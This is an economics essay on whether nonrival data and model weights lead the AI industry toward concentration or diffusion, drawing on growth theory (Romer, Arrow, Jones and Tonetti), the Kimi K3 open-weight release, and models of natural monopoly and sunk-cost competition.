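# Whether nonrival data and model weights push AI toward concentration or diffusion

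## Why data and model weights are not like oil

A good is rival when one party's use of it leaves less for others, and nonrival when any number of parties can use it at once with no loss to any of them. Oil is rival because once a car burns a litre, no one else can use it. Theorems are nonrival, and so are the data and model weights used in artificial intelligence (AI). The data are the text, images and records on which developers train models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

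People draw opposite conclusions from nonrivalry about who will end up holding AI. Some argue that because a second copy of a model costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from the first owner, capability should spread through publication, sale, theft or imitation until many parties have it. Others argue that the market should narrow to a few firms. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) is a large one-time cost, after which the developer can serve one customer or a hundred million from the same weights, so the firm with the most customers pays the least per customer for training. Economists call this increasing returns, because doubling every input, including the nonrival ones, more than doubles output.

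The arguments for concentration and for diffusion both begin with a true premise, but nonrivalry alone doesn't determine which outcome follows. That depends on whether the holder of a file can stop others from copying it, and on what a person needs besides the copy.

### Five inputs on one grid

Excludability, the holder's ability to keep others from using a good, is separate from rivalry. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990), which built a theory of economic growth on nonrival inputs, treats rivalry as purely technological. Excludability depends on both technology and the law, and comes in degrees. Romer's example is the code of a computer program, which any number of people could run, though copyright, encryption or copy protection can stop them.

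Rivalry and excludability give four combinations. Oil is rival and excludable. A fishery is rival, but it is hard to keep other boats out. Over-the-air television is nonrival, and a broadcaster cannot stop anyone with an aerial from watching. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a policy research group, uses the fishery and television examples in its account of how the political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom devised this classification. Software is nonrival but excludable, as is much of what matters in AI.

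| Input | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | No | Yes, if the holder keeps it private or under contract; text on the open web, only weakly |
| Weights | No | Yes, as long as the developer keeps the file; after publication, only through a licence |
| Know-how (methods, designs, tricks of the trade) | No | Weakly, because papers and departing staff spread it |
| Compute (chips and the time to run them) | Yes | Yes |
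| Skilled staff | Yes | Yes, by employment contract, until they leave |

Romer distinguishes know-how from the skills of the people who use it. Once a design exists, people can use it in any number of places at once. The ability to add belongs to a person who can only be in one place at a time, and teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first. A method for keeping a long training run stable is therefore nonrival, but an engineer who knows how to apply it is rival, because two companies cannot use the same hours of that engineer's time.

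Weights are harder to classify. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, divide information into ideas, which are instructions for making something, and data, which is everything else. By that definition a trained model is an idea. In their example of a self-driving car, the software's fitted parameters are the idea and the driving records used to train it are data. They also observe that ideas tend to leak because engineers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, whereas a firm can encrypt a large dataset and monitor who accesses it. Weights can be protected in the same way as a large dataset. Nobody can memorize a trillion numbers, so a developer can guard its weights much better than the methods that produced them.

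Exclusion of this kind lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI began selling access to its model Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison (2026), *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). TechNode reported on 5 November that the weights had been published (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Until publication, Moonshot could keep everyone else from running the weights. Publication did not change the weights, but it left Moonshot with only the terms of a licence to restrict their use.

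### Copying a model and running it

Kimi K3, an earlier model whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second link could transfer it in about 37 minutes.

The real file is smaller because the model stores its weights in a four-bit format, or about half a byte per parameter, according to Moonshot AI's technical summary, *Kimi K3*. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size as 1.56 terabytes, and the cloud company Hyperstack measured 1,560.94 gigabytes when it downloaded the files. The same link can transfer them in about 21 minutes. Copying the files leaves Moonshot's own copy intact. By the time Willison wrote, on the day of the release, seven firms were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that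 sends users' requests to the host they choose.

But running the model, which engineers call inference, takes a lot of fast memory. K3 reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. It uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token, but which ones it uses varies, so all of them have to be in fast memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind a widely used program for serving models, reports that K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen B200 chips. In the team's test with sixteen GB300 chips serving a single user, K3 wrote 118 tokens a second, or 370 when a small extra model drafted tokens for K3 to check.

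Few people can have sixteen B200 chips to themselves. Lambda, which rents out hardware, ran K3 on sixteen of them with 32 requests in progress at once, each with 8,192 tokens to read and 2,048 to write. The machine produced about 298 tokens a second in total, or 9 per user. Each user therefore waits nearly four minutes for an answer, and each answer uses about 110 chip-seconds that nobody else can use. These are a vendor's own measurements of one workload, and better software will improve on them, but chip-seconds will still be rival.

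K3's weights are free to download, but running the model costs money. Hyperstack got it working on 32 older H100 chips, which it rents out for $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a thirty-day month of continuous use.

### How data became "the new oil"

The best-known comparison for data as an economic resource, "data is the new oil", implies roughly the opposite of all this. It was the title of a speech that the British mathematician Clive Humby gave to a conference of the Association of National Advertisers in 2006, according to *Data as a commodity*, a page by the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator. Humby was thinking of processing, and the University of Sheffield's profile *Clive Humby* explains the comparison in terms of refining, by-products and distilling data until it is useful to a business. The often-quoted gloss that data is valuable but "if unrefined it cannot really be used"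 comes from a November 2006 blog post by Michael Palmer, quoted in SAS's *Is data the new oil?* (2013).

In 2017 *The Economist* devoted a briefing and an editorial to comparing data to oil. It emphasized market power, describing how a new commodity gives rise to a lucrative industry and antitrust regulators step in against whoever controls its flow. (A BBC article that disputes the comparison quotes the passage, and the University of Sheffield's *A review of: Data is not the new oil from BBC* reproduces it.) The comparison had begun as a remark about how little raw data is worth, but it became a forecast that whoever holds the data will control the market. The original remark holds up well, but the forecast has problems at nearly every point where data differs from crude oil. Those problems do not always favour diffusion.

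### Six differences, and what each does to the market

Burning a barrel of oil uses it up, and an owner who sells a barrel today cannot sell it tomorrow. Training a model on a dataset leaves the dataset intact, and more data keeps arriving. *Data as the New Oil* (Farronato 2025) adds that AI models now produce some of this data themselves, so one generation's output ends up in the next one's training data, with uncertain effects on quality. Nobody can corner such a resource by buying up the stock and waiting for the rest to run out. Data is scarce only where someone keeps others from using it. *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (Varian 2019) therefore proposes asking who has access to data, and for what, instead of who owns it. Varian was Google's chief economist, and Google had an interest in playing down ownership, but economists without such ties also describe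 data as nonrival.

Unlike barrels of oil of the same grade, datasets are mostly not interchangeable. The Center for Growth and Opportunity cites a study in which Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg asked engineers and executives how they would use exported Facebook data to build a competitor. The data proved too thin to recreate Facebook and too specific to Facebook to be much use for anything else. When Caesars Entertainment, a casino business, went through bankruptcy, assessors valued its customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, more than any other asset. The ombudsman nonetheless expected the programme to be hard to sell, because another company would struggle to fit the records into its own scheme. A newcomer therefore cannot simply buy equivalent data at a market price, and an incumbent cannot easily sell the data it has.

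The Center offers these cases as an objection to Jones and Tonetti, who expect large gains from sharing data across firms. The cases are a fair reason to expect smaller gains, but they don't show that data is rival. Facebook can still make full use of its records after someone exports them, however little they are worth to the recipient. Both cases also concern one company's records of its own customers. The books, program code and web pages that language models learn from are not tailored to any one developer in this way.

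Data is harder to price than oil. Traders can quote oil by the barrel because they know what a barrel contains, but a buyer of data can judge its worth only after seeing what it reveals. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, and Farronato counts it among the main obstacles to property rights in data. Rival sellers of the same data would also undercut one another until the price reached zero, because an extra copy costs nothing. Jones and Tonetti, in a plain-language account of their work, note that under perfect competition no equilibrium exists with a positive and finite amount of data sold. Companies are left to negotiate privately, where a large buyer has the advantage over a single author, or to collect data themselves. Google collected its own when it began work on voice recognition with no recordings. According to Varian, it launched a telephone directory that people could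 talk to and learned from millions of their requests.

Whoever holds a barrel of oil keeps it from everyone else, but the seller of a dataset still has it after the sale and can sell it again. A thief who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Even if the owner recovers the stolen copy, others may exist.

A firm can sell its data and still keep it, but Jones and Tonetti show why it may not sell freely. In their model, selling data earns the firm money but raises the odds that a competitor will use the data to displace it. The firm therefore sells less than would be good for society, or none at all. Jones and Tonetti give the example of hospitals that each train a skin-cancer program only on images from their own patients, when every program could learn from all the patients in the country. This is more wasteful than hoarding oil, because a hospital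 that shared its images would still have all of them. As with oil, a few holders end up with a valuable stock, but here the hoarding results from nonrivalry, which oil lacks.

Ten barrels of oil are worth about ten times as much as one, but the value of a piece of data depends on what other data the developer has. Farronato points out that generative models learn from many small sources, which may reinforce or replace one another, so it is hard to say what any one of them contributed. This weakens individual owners, whose data a developer would hardly miss, and strengthens whoever has assembled a large collection. But assembling a collection does not make the material unavailable to others. Common Crawl, which Varian mentions, holds petabytes of web pages for others to use, and a second developer who trains on them takes nothing from the first.

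Oil also stays useful in storage. Farronato contrasts data that does the same, such as a person's date of birth, with recent searches and purchases, which soon lose their relevance. When data goes out of date quickly, a large stockpile gives a firm little protection against competitors, and the advantage goes to the firm with a steady supply from a service that people are using now. This is the starting point of the data feedback loop, in which more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. The strength of this loop in practice has to be measured.

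Model weights do not decay, but better models overtake them. In July 2026, Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for K3. In October it offered K3.1 Pro for $2 and $10. A developer that has paid for a frontier model may have only months to recover its costs at a high price, which favours firms that already have customers.

### Where the comparison holds

The original remark was right about refining. Farronato recalls that Edwin Drake's 1859 well in Titusville, Pennsylvania, shut down soon after it opened, because crude was good for little except lamps and fetched too low a price. The fortunes came after decades of work on distillation and cracking. Data likewise went unused until algorithms and chips could process it. Training is the equivalent of refining for AI models, and it uses up chip time and engineers' hours, both of which are rival. This is the part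 of the AI industry most likely to behave like the oil industry.

Contracts can also make data more like oil. Varian explains that holders usually license data for particular uses rather than sell it outright. In the United States, copyright does not protect raw facts such as those in a telephone directory, but a licence can forbid resale, and a court will enforce it like any other contract. An exclusive licence binds the supplier to deal with nobody else, so only one firm may use the data even though it is nonrival. Varian warns that exclusivity without good reason limits what people can do with data.

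Copyright has a similar effect on books, journalism and pictures. *The New York Times*, Getty Images and other owners consider training AI models on their work to be outside fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. If courts agree, developers would have to pay for material that any of them could once collect from the web. That would bring money to authors and favour the developers best able to pay.

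Expert labour is the clearest example of a rival input to AI data. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, writes that Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying specialists in fields such as mathematics, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning, which AI developers then use for training. A physician who spends an hour on one company's problems cannot spend it on another's, and the thousandth worked solution takes about as much time as the first. The written solutions are nonrival once they exist, but the company that paid for them has a strong incentive to keep them private.

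A cheaper route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It lets a developer acquire some of what expert data taught the stronger model without paying the experts or holding the stronger model's weights. Beren suspects that Chinese developers prefer distillation for this reason, but thinks people exaggerate how much those developers depend on it.

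### What can concentrate, and what can spread

How widely model weights spread depends on how the developer releases them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its own or a partner's service, while anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. In the Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, such as the OLMo models of the research institute Ai2.

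Most releases that people call open fall well short of that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable ones and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open source. Kimi K3 is typical. NVIDIA's model site lists the size, collection and labelling of its training data as undisclosed. Its licence also requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million in a year. Willison credits Moonshot for calling K3 open-weight and never open source. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many such terms, so it is uncertain how much exclusion they achieve.

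In AI, concentration means that a few firms hold most of something, and diffusion means that it spreads to many parties. This can be the ability to train frontier models, possession of weights, revenue, or use, and one can concentrate while another spreads. For example, anyone with enough disk space can have a copy of K3's weights, but hardly any of those people could have trained the model, because they lack the compute, the staff and the undisclosed data. Most could not run it either, so they pay a host for access.

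In August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights. But this ranking covers only traffic that passes through OpenRouter, so it leaves out what companies buy directly from closed developers. Token counts also don't measure revenue, because a host that charges less per token has to process more tokens to earn the same amount.

Wide use can also coexist with concentrated control. A closed model may have a hundred million users, but one company still holds the weights and can reprice, alter or withdraw the model for all of them on the same day.

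## What growth theory says about inputs that can be copied

Growth economists studied nonrival inputs decades before anyone trained a large AI model. They wanted to explain why firms spend money on new designs when anyone could use a finished design at no further cost. Their work supports part of the case for diffusion and part of the case for concentration. Society gains most when as many people as possible use a nonrival input, but the firms that make or collect it often earn more by restricting it.

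### The replication argument

Romer gives the example of a company that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the company needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design in both places. If it had also doubled the design time to 20,000 hours and come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make, it would have doubled every input and tripled its output, measured in megabytes of storage.

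In symbols, let X stand for all the rival inputs (factories, workers, materials), A for the nonrival ones, and F(A, X) for output. Building copies of the factory raises output in proportion, so for any multiple λ greater than one:

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

If a better design is worth anything at all, multiplying A by λ as well must yield more than that:

F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X)

This is increasing returns, and it rules out the market that economics textbooks start from. In that market no firm can influence prices, and each input earns its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit of it brings. But because output rises in exact proportion to the rival inputs, paying each of them its marginal product uses up all of the output. Nothing remains for the design:

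F(A, X) = X · ∂F/∂X < A · ∂F/∂A + X · ∂F/∂X

A company that sold its drives at marginal cost would take in just enough to pay its workers and the interest on its factory, and would never recover the cost of the 10,000 hours of engineering.

So someone has to pay for the design in another way. Romer describes how Robert Solow treated technology as a free gift to every firm, Karl Shell had the government pay for it, and Kenneth Arrow, in a paper on learning by doing, treated knowledge as a side effect of investment. Romer objects that Arrow's solution works only if firms can't keep any of the knowledge to themselves, and cites a 1988 result by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that competition among many firms cannot last if they can keep some of it. This matters for AI because the records a company gathers from its model's users are a side effect of selling the service, and the company can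 keep them.

Romer's solution is market power. Each firm controls the design of one product and charges more for that product than it costs to make. Anyone may enter the market by paying for a new design, and firms keep entering until their profits just cover the cost of designing, so the economy has many firms, each with a monopoly over one product. Nonrivalry therefore implies that some firm must be able to charge more than marginal cost, but not that a few firms will dominate. How many firms survive depends on the fixed cost and on how closely their products compete.

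Market power over copyable goods is also hard to measure. Economists often use the markup, the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025), in *Data sales and data dilution*, point out that markups cannot measure competition among sellers of data, because one more copy of most data products costs nothing to make. A high markup could reflect monopoly or just free copying.

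### Why information is hard to sell and wasteful to restrict

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why owners of information often can't make money by selling it. Buyers cannot judge information before they have seen it, and any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and resell it. Without legal protection, the owner's only effective monopoly is to use the information privately. Arrow thought this inefficient for society and possibly not much use to the owner either, since other people might be able to exploit the information better.

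Developers of closed models avoid part of this problem, because a customer who buys a model's answers gets no weights to resell. But Arrow expected information to leak even when its owner never sells it, because using it productively is "bound to reveal it, at least in part". Distillation depends on such a leak, since a competitor can train its own model on the answers.

If the owner does manage to protect the information, too few people use it. When passing on information costs nothing, the best use of it is to give it to everyone who could benefit, and any price above zero turns some of them away. But giving it away leaves nobody with a reason to invest in research. Arrow writes that private enterprise supports invention by letting inventors restrict use, and "precisely to the extent that it is successful, there is an underutilization" of what they found. He remarks that an ideal socialist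 economy would reward inventors separately and charge users nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a closed model. Running it takes chips, so the efficient price is the cost of the chip time. A developer that charges more than this to recover the cost of training turns away users who would have paid for the chip time but won't pay the higher price.

Arrow also gives a reason to expect research to concentrate in large companies. Research is risky, and nobody will insure it, because a researcher insured against failure has less reason to succeed. He argues that the only way to reduce this problem within private enterprise is for large corporations to run many projects at once, each small compared with the corporation's revenue, so that the successes pay for the failures. He considers this solution imperfect, but it would still give an advantage to AI developers with large revenues from other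 businesses, which can afford a failed training run.

### A model of shared data

Arrow and Romer were concerned with inventions. Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to data, and their model gives a rough idea of how much is at stake. Each firm i makes its own version of a product, such as a self-driving car, from data and labour:

Y_i = D_i^η · L_i

The exponent η (eta) measures how strongly a firm's output responds to its data. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.06, which means that doubling a firm's data raises its output by about 4%, while doubling its labour doubles output. Paying workers their marginal product would use up all of the firm's output, and paying for data in the same way would take another 6%, which is Romer's shortfall.

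Each unit that customers consume creates one unit of data, as every mile of driving creates a record of that mile. A firm can learn from its own customers and from those of other firms:

D_i = α·x·Y_i + (1 − α)·B

Here x is the fraction of its own customers' records that the firm uses, B is the pool of records that all firms make available to one another, and α sets the importance of the firm's own records relative to the pool. The model captures nonrivalry by letting every firm use the entire pool at once, which is why B has no subscript i. More output also creates more data, which raises output again. This feedback raises the effective exponent from η to η/(1 − η), or from 0.06 to about 0.064.

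In the model, a firm that shares its data reduces consumers' privacy somewhat and makes it more likely that a competitor will displace the firm. Jones and Tonetti set this risk so that a firm that shared everything would last five years on average. Shareholders care a great deal about that risk, but society has much less reason to. *Consumers should own their data* explains that the knowledge of how to make the product outlasts the firm, and a new firm takes over.

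Jones and Tonetti compare four ways of deciding how much data firms share. The table gives results from their 2019 working paper. They offer these as a numerical example and warn against treating them as a formal calibration to the US economy.

| Who decides | Share of data that other firms use | Firms per million workers | Production workers per firm | Welfare, relative to the best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
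| An ideal planner (the best case) | 56% | 1,002 | 798 | 100% |
| Consumers, who own their data | 49% | 955 | 848 | 99.5% |
| Firms, which own the data | 13% | 867 | 953 | 92.5% |
| The government, which bans data sales | 0% | 843 | 987 | 39.6% |

The welfare figures combine consumption and privacy. When firms own the data, people are as well off as they would be in the best case with consumption cut by 7.5%. The American Economic Association's *Open access* (2020), a summary of the work that includes an interview with Tonetti, reports that firms sell their competitors only a quarter as much data as consumers would if they owned it.

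In the table, the economy is also more concentrated when firms own data than when consumers do, with about 9% fewer firms and firms that are about 12% larger. The effect on turnover is much greater. Under consumer ownership, about 4.8% of firms lose their market to a newcomer each year, so a firm lasts about 21 years on average. Under firm ownership the rate is 0.3%, so a firm lasts roughly 300 years. The exact number means little because it depends on assumptions about how sharing data leads to displacement, but hoarding data in this model mainly protects existing firms.

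Consumers do almost as well as the planner because they earn money from every sale of their data and lose nothing when one carmaker displaces another. They still sell slightly too little, because firms with market power pay less for data than it is worth to society. The result also assumes that consumers cannot commit to selling to only one firm. If they could, they would accept payment for exclusive access, and the outcome would be the same as when firms own the data. Consumer ownership therefore works only if the law forbids exclusive contracts or consumers cannot commit to them.

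Jones and Tonetti were most uncertain about how much harm lost privacy and displacement cause, so they tried a wide range of values for both. Consumer ownership of data did better on average, by 3% to 8% depending on η. Firm ownership did better in some cases, but by less than 1%.

The ban is so harmful, even though doubling a firm's data adds only 4% to its output, because it stops a large number of firms from learning from one another. The example has 100 million workers, which implies about 95,000 firms under consumer ownership. For the same sales, each firm then has roughly 47,000 times as much data to learn from as it would under a ban. Even with an exponent of 0.064, that is enough to double consumption. Growth is also slower under the ban, at 0.67% a year instead of 0.79%, because firms no longer learn more as the economy expands. The 39.6% is therefore an estimate for an economy with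 tens of thousands of firms whose data are all equally useful to each other, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier AI models.

### Ten firms that pool their data

Suppose an industry has ten firms, each with the same number of workers and the same amount of data, and all the data is equally useful to every firm. If they pool it, each firm has ten times as much data as before, with no extra labour. With an exponent of 0.06 on data, each firm's output rises by a factor of 10^0.06, or about 1.15, and the industry gains the equivalent of one and a half extra firms. Because the extra output generates more data, the gain rises from 15% to about 16%.

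The exponent of 0.06 is an informed guess. It comes from what Jones and Tonetti call a casual guess that data accounts for no more than 5% of GDP. They treat 10% as a firm upper limit, which implies an exponent of about 0.12. Over the range they consider, from 0.03 to 0.12, the ten firms would gain between 7% and 32%. They also looked at how error rates in image recognition fall with more data, but they had no way of converting error rates into productivity. None of this measures how much additional data is worth to an AI developer, which would have to be found by experiment.

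Pooling data makes every firm more productive but gives none an advantage over the others. If one firm had all ten datasets and each of the others had only its own, that firm would be 15% more productive than each competitor. Even if the other nine firms pooled their data, a firm that used the pool without contributing would keep a small lead, because it would learn from ten datasets and they would learn from nine. Each firm therefore has a reason to withhold its own data while wanting access to the others'.

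Jones and Tonetti observe that the firms in their model would like to merge into a single firm covering the whole economy, since it could use all the data without any risk that a competitor would benefit. For example, if two hospital networks merge, they can train a diagnostic program on data from both sets of patients. Nonrivalry makes it efficient to use data widely, but that could happen through many firms that share data or one firm that owns everything. The single firm would get the full benefit of the data, but it would be a monopoly.

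A government could instead force firms to share their data. In slides for a 2020 conference, Jones and Tonetti list the drawbacks, including that firms would have less reason to collect data. They suggest that narrower requirements might work better, such as having airlines share safety data after a crash.

The same question arises between countries. Ideas eventually spread across borders, which is why being smaller than China does not make Hong Kong much poorer. Data is easier to withhold, so Jones and Tonetti ask whether a country with a large population could gain a lasting advantage from its data, or whether a government could create one by having its firms share data with each other but not with foreigners. They leave the question open.

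### Whether data is nonrival in practice

The Center for Growth and Opportunity cites Facebook's exported data and the Caesars loyalty programme as examples of data that transfers badly. It argues from them that Jones and Tonetti have modelled a world in which no firm's data is specific to that firm, rather than nonrivalry itself. If Uber's driving records were useless to Tesla, the Center says, the scale effect would vanish and the production function would become undefined.

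The last claim is wrong. When the government bans data sales, the firms in the model learn only from their own customers, and they still produce, but less. The Center is right, though, that the gain from pooling depends on how well one firm's data suits another. Suppose a record from another firm in the ten-firm industry is worth a tenth as much as one of a firm's own. Each firm would have the equivalent of 1.9 datasets instead of ten, and the gain would drop from 15% to about 4%.

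The Center also objects that many firms cannot use even their own data. It cites an IBM review of surveys in which a quarter of technology projects failed outright and another 20% to 25% brought no return. Putting data to work takes engineers, computers and substantial reorganisation, all of which are rival. Romer's argument already allows for this, because those inputs belong in X, and a firm needs more of them as it grows. Romer also accepts that nonrivalry is an idealisation, since a design must always be stored on paper or disk. His argument requires only that copying be trivially cheap compared with creating the original.

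Firms also keep much of the most valuable data to themselves. They can do this because the data is excludable, meaning that they can prevent others from using it. The hoarding result depends on excludability.

A more serious challenge is that firms can use data to work out how much each customer is willing to pay and charge accordingly. Jones and Tonetti deliberately leave this out, but Asriyan (2025), in *The Macroeconomics of Data*, includes it. Data then helps firms decide what to produce and how much, but also lets them extract more money from their customers, so better data processing may leave society better or worse off. Limiting the use of data, especially by large firms, may be desirable. This applies mainly to customer records, since the books and web pages that language models learn from reveal little about what any particular customer would pay.

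### From data to weights

Romer's and Arrow's arguments apply fairly easily to model weights because a trained model, like Romer's disk-drive design, is expensive to create and cheap to copy. The comparison between owners of data applies to weights much less well.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, every sale produces data, so nobody has to pay to create it. Hoarding data is therefore almost pure waste, apart from the privacy it protects. They mention that some data does cost money to make, as when Waymo builds artificial towns to test its cars, but their results are for data that comes free with sales. Weights exist only if a developer pays for a training run, and a developer might not pay for one if it expected to have to hand over the weights at the cost of copying. Some of what looks like hoarding funds the training, so Jones and Tonetti's estimates of the losses from hoarding would be too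 high for weights.

Copied weights also produce much closer substitutes for the original product than copied data does. A carmaker that obtains Tesla's driving records still has to build its own car and train its own software, whereas a company that obtains a model's weights can sell the same service if it has enough chips. When seven hosts offered Kimi K3 on the day of its release, customers had no reason other than price, speed and reliability to prefer one over another.

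Prices depend on how readily customers switch between products, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In models like Jones and Tonetti's, a firm charges σ/(σ − 1) times its marginal cost. They set σ to 4, which gives a price a third above cost. At 20 the markup is about 5%, and for identical products it is zero. A developer whose competitors all had its weights could cover the cost of running the model, but would need another source of money to pay for training.

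Model weights also have no equivalent of the consumers who own their data. Drivers have a plausible claim to the records of their own trips and can sell them to several carmakers. Authors may have a claim on the text used to train a model, but this doesn't entitle them to license the weights to a second developer. Only the original developer can decide to share the weights, and it stands to lose the most if others use them. The closest equivalent to Shell's solution would be for a government or charity to pay for the training and publish the weights. The risk of misuse would also have to be weighed against the benefits of sharing. Lost privacy is the only harm to society in Jones and Tonetti's model, but people could use a capable AI model to do other kinds of harm.

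The theory also fails if products are too close as substitutes, because Jones and Tonetti's equations work only when η is smaller than 1/σ. Beyond that limit, each increase in a firm's sales reduces its cost per unit by more than it reduces the price, so the firm can always profit by growing. If η is 0.06, the limit is an elasticity of about 17, and if η is 0.12, it is about 8. Jones and Tonetti's value of 4 is well below both. If customers come to regard AI models as nearly interchangeable, and developers keep learning from their own users, the industry could pass the limit, and growth theory's many small monopolies would no longer be a stable outcome.

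## When competition between AI developers tips towards a few firms

In growth theory, many small monopolies can coexist as long as customers see their products as different. To work out how many AI developers can survive when customers see little difference between their products, economists use models of a single industry, which start from firms' costs.

### The cost of a second training run

Suppose that training a frontier model costs $5 billion and serving it costs $1 per million tokens. Customers want a billion units of a million tokens each over the twelve months before a better model replaces it. These round numbers are illustrative and don't describe any actual developer. One firm would spend $6 billion, or $6 per unit. If two firms each train a model and split the customers equally, each spends $5.5 billion to sell half a billion units, or $11 per unit. With five firms, the figure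 is $26 per unit.

Economists call this a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. The duplication matters less when demand is high. If customers wanted 100 billion units, the average cost would be $1.05 with one firm and $1.10 with two, a difference few customers would notice.

The price the leader has to charge depends on how long it stays ahead. Suppose customers buy a steady 83 million or so units a month, and a rival then matches the model and drives the price down to the $1 cost of serving. The leader has to recover the whole $5 billion before then.

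| Months before a rival matches the model | Margin the leader needs each month | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $417 million | $6 |
| 6 | $833 million | $11 |
| 4 | $1.25 billion | $16 |
| 2 | $2.5 billion | $31 |

With a four-month lead, the leader must earn three times as much each month as it would with a full year. The table also assumes that customers buy as much at $31 as at $6. If half of them left at $16, the leader would have to charge the other half $31, and some of those would leave too. If the lead is too short, no price repays the training, and a developer that expects to be matched that quickly has no commercial reason to train the model.

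The leader does better if it keeps some margin after the rival arrives. If the two firms split the market for the remaining eight months and each earns $2 per unit above the cost of serving, the leader collects another $667 million, and the price it needs during its four-month lead falls from $16 to $14.

### Why prices may fall to the cost of serving

The idea that the leader's margin vanishes goes back to Joseph Bertrand in 1883. If two firms sell identical products at $6, either can take every customer by charging $5.99, and the other then has the same reason to charge $5.98. The undercutting stops only at $1, the cost of serving one more unit. Both firms have then lost their $5 billion in training costs, but they keep selling because closing down would not recover that sunk cost.

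When two developers have already trained models that are close substitutes, customers gain from the low prices of Bertrand competition while it lasts. But a developer that foresees this competition before training a matching model will not pay to train it. The first developer would then have the market to itself and could charge a monopoly price.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, thought the AI market of November 2024 was close to Bertrand competition. On a leaderboard where users choose the better of two answers, OpenAI's best model had about a 55% chance of beating Google's and a 58% chance of beating Anthropic's. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of serving the models. The paper's first draft, from September 2023, had described OpenAI's GPT-4 as far ahead. A little over a year later, sixteen laboratories had overtaken the original GPT-4,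 including xAI, which had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Those prices and rankings are two years old, but the speed of the reversal is a reason to distrust forecasts based on which firm is leading.

Two things can keep prices above the cost of serving customers even when models score about the same. A firm can undercut its rival only if it has enough chips to serve the customers it attracts, so when chips are scarce, both firms can sell all their capacity at a price well above that cost. The products may also be less alike than their overall scores suggest.

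*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers that each divide their investment among several capabilities, such as mathematics and coding, to win as many comparisons with rivals as they can. Developers that are as good as one another at turning money into each capability can end up with identical models. In one example, each of two developers is four times as productive as the other in one capability, and each invests only in its own strength. Data from the leaderboard LM Arena and from OpenRouter fit a mixture of convergence and specialization. Developers improved most where they lagged, and the frontier became more crowded, but developers kept advantages in particular categories and usage spread across more developers. Leaderboard data show which answers people prefer, but not how much more they would pay for them.

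*Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and energy investment, considers two developers that choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. Competition can reduce what each earns from extra capability, and when the potential revenue is too small to support both, only one remains.

### When a bigger market means bigger training runs

In the example, more demand makes room for more firms because training always costs $5 billion. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton considered markets where firms choose the size of their sunk costs. If spending more makes the product more attractive, a growing market gives every firm a reason to spend more, and the cost of competing rises with the market.

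A textbook version of the argument makes the difference clear. Suppose customers spend a fixed total S on the product, and firms compete by deciding how much to sell, which is a gentler form of competition than Bertrand's. Each of n identical firms then earns S/n² before paying its sunk cost F. New firms enter until that amount just covers F:

n = √(S/F)

If F stays at $5 billion, concentration falls as the market grows. A $20 billion market supports two firms, a $125 billion market supports five and a $500 billion market supports ten.

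Now let firms buy quality, and let the cost of quality u be proportional to u^β, so that with β = 2 a model twice as good in customers' eyes costs four times as much. Each firm raises quality until the extra sales no longer repay the extra cost. Combining that condition with free entry gives:

n + 1/n = 2 + β/2

The number of firms the market can support does not depend on its size. With β = 2 there is room for 2.6 firms, in practice two, and with β = 3 there is room for three, whether customers spend $20 billion or $500 billion. The number rises with β because a firm gains less from outspending its rivals when quality is expensive.

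Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Where firms advertised little, larger national markets tended to be less concentrated. Where advertising mattered, a few firms held a large share even in the biggest markets. The market for frontier models resembles the second group if customers will pay more for, or switch to, a better model. They won't for tasks that a cheap model already does well, such as sorting emails, so the market for those tasks should behave like the first group. The two markets could therefore have quite different levels of concentration.

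### Scale, scope and the owners of the inputs

Besides the economies of scale in the example, Korinek and Vipra point to economies of scope, meaning savings from making several products together. One model can copyedit, plan holidays, check code and give health advice. A rival that wants only the copyediting market still has to pay for a general model or rent one.

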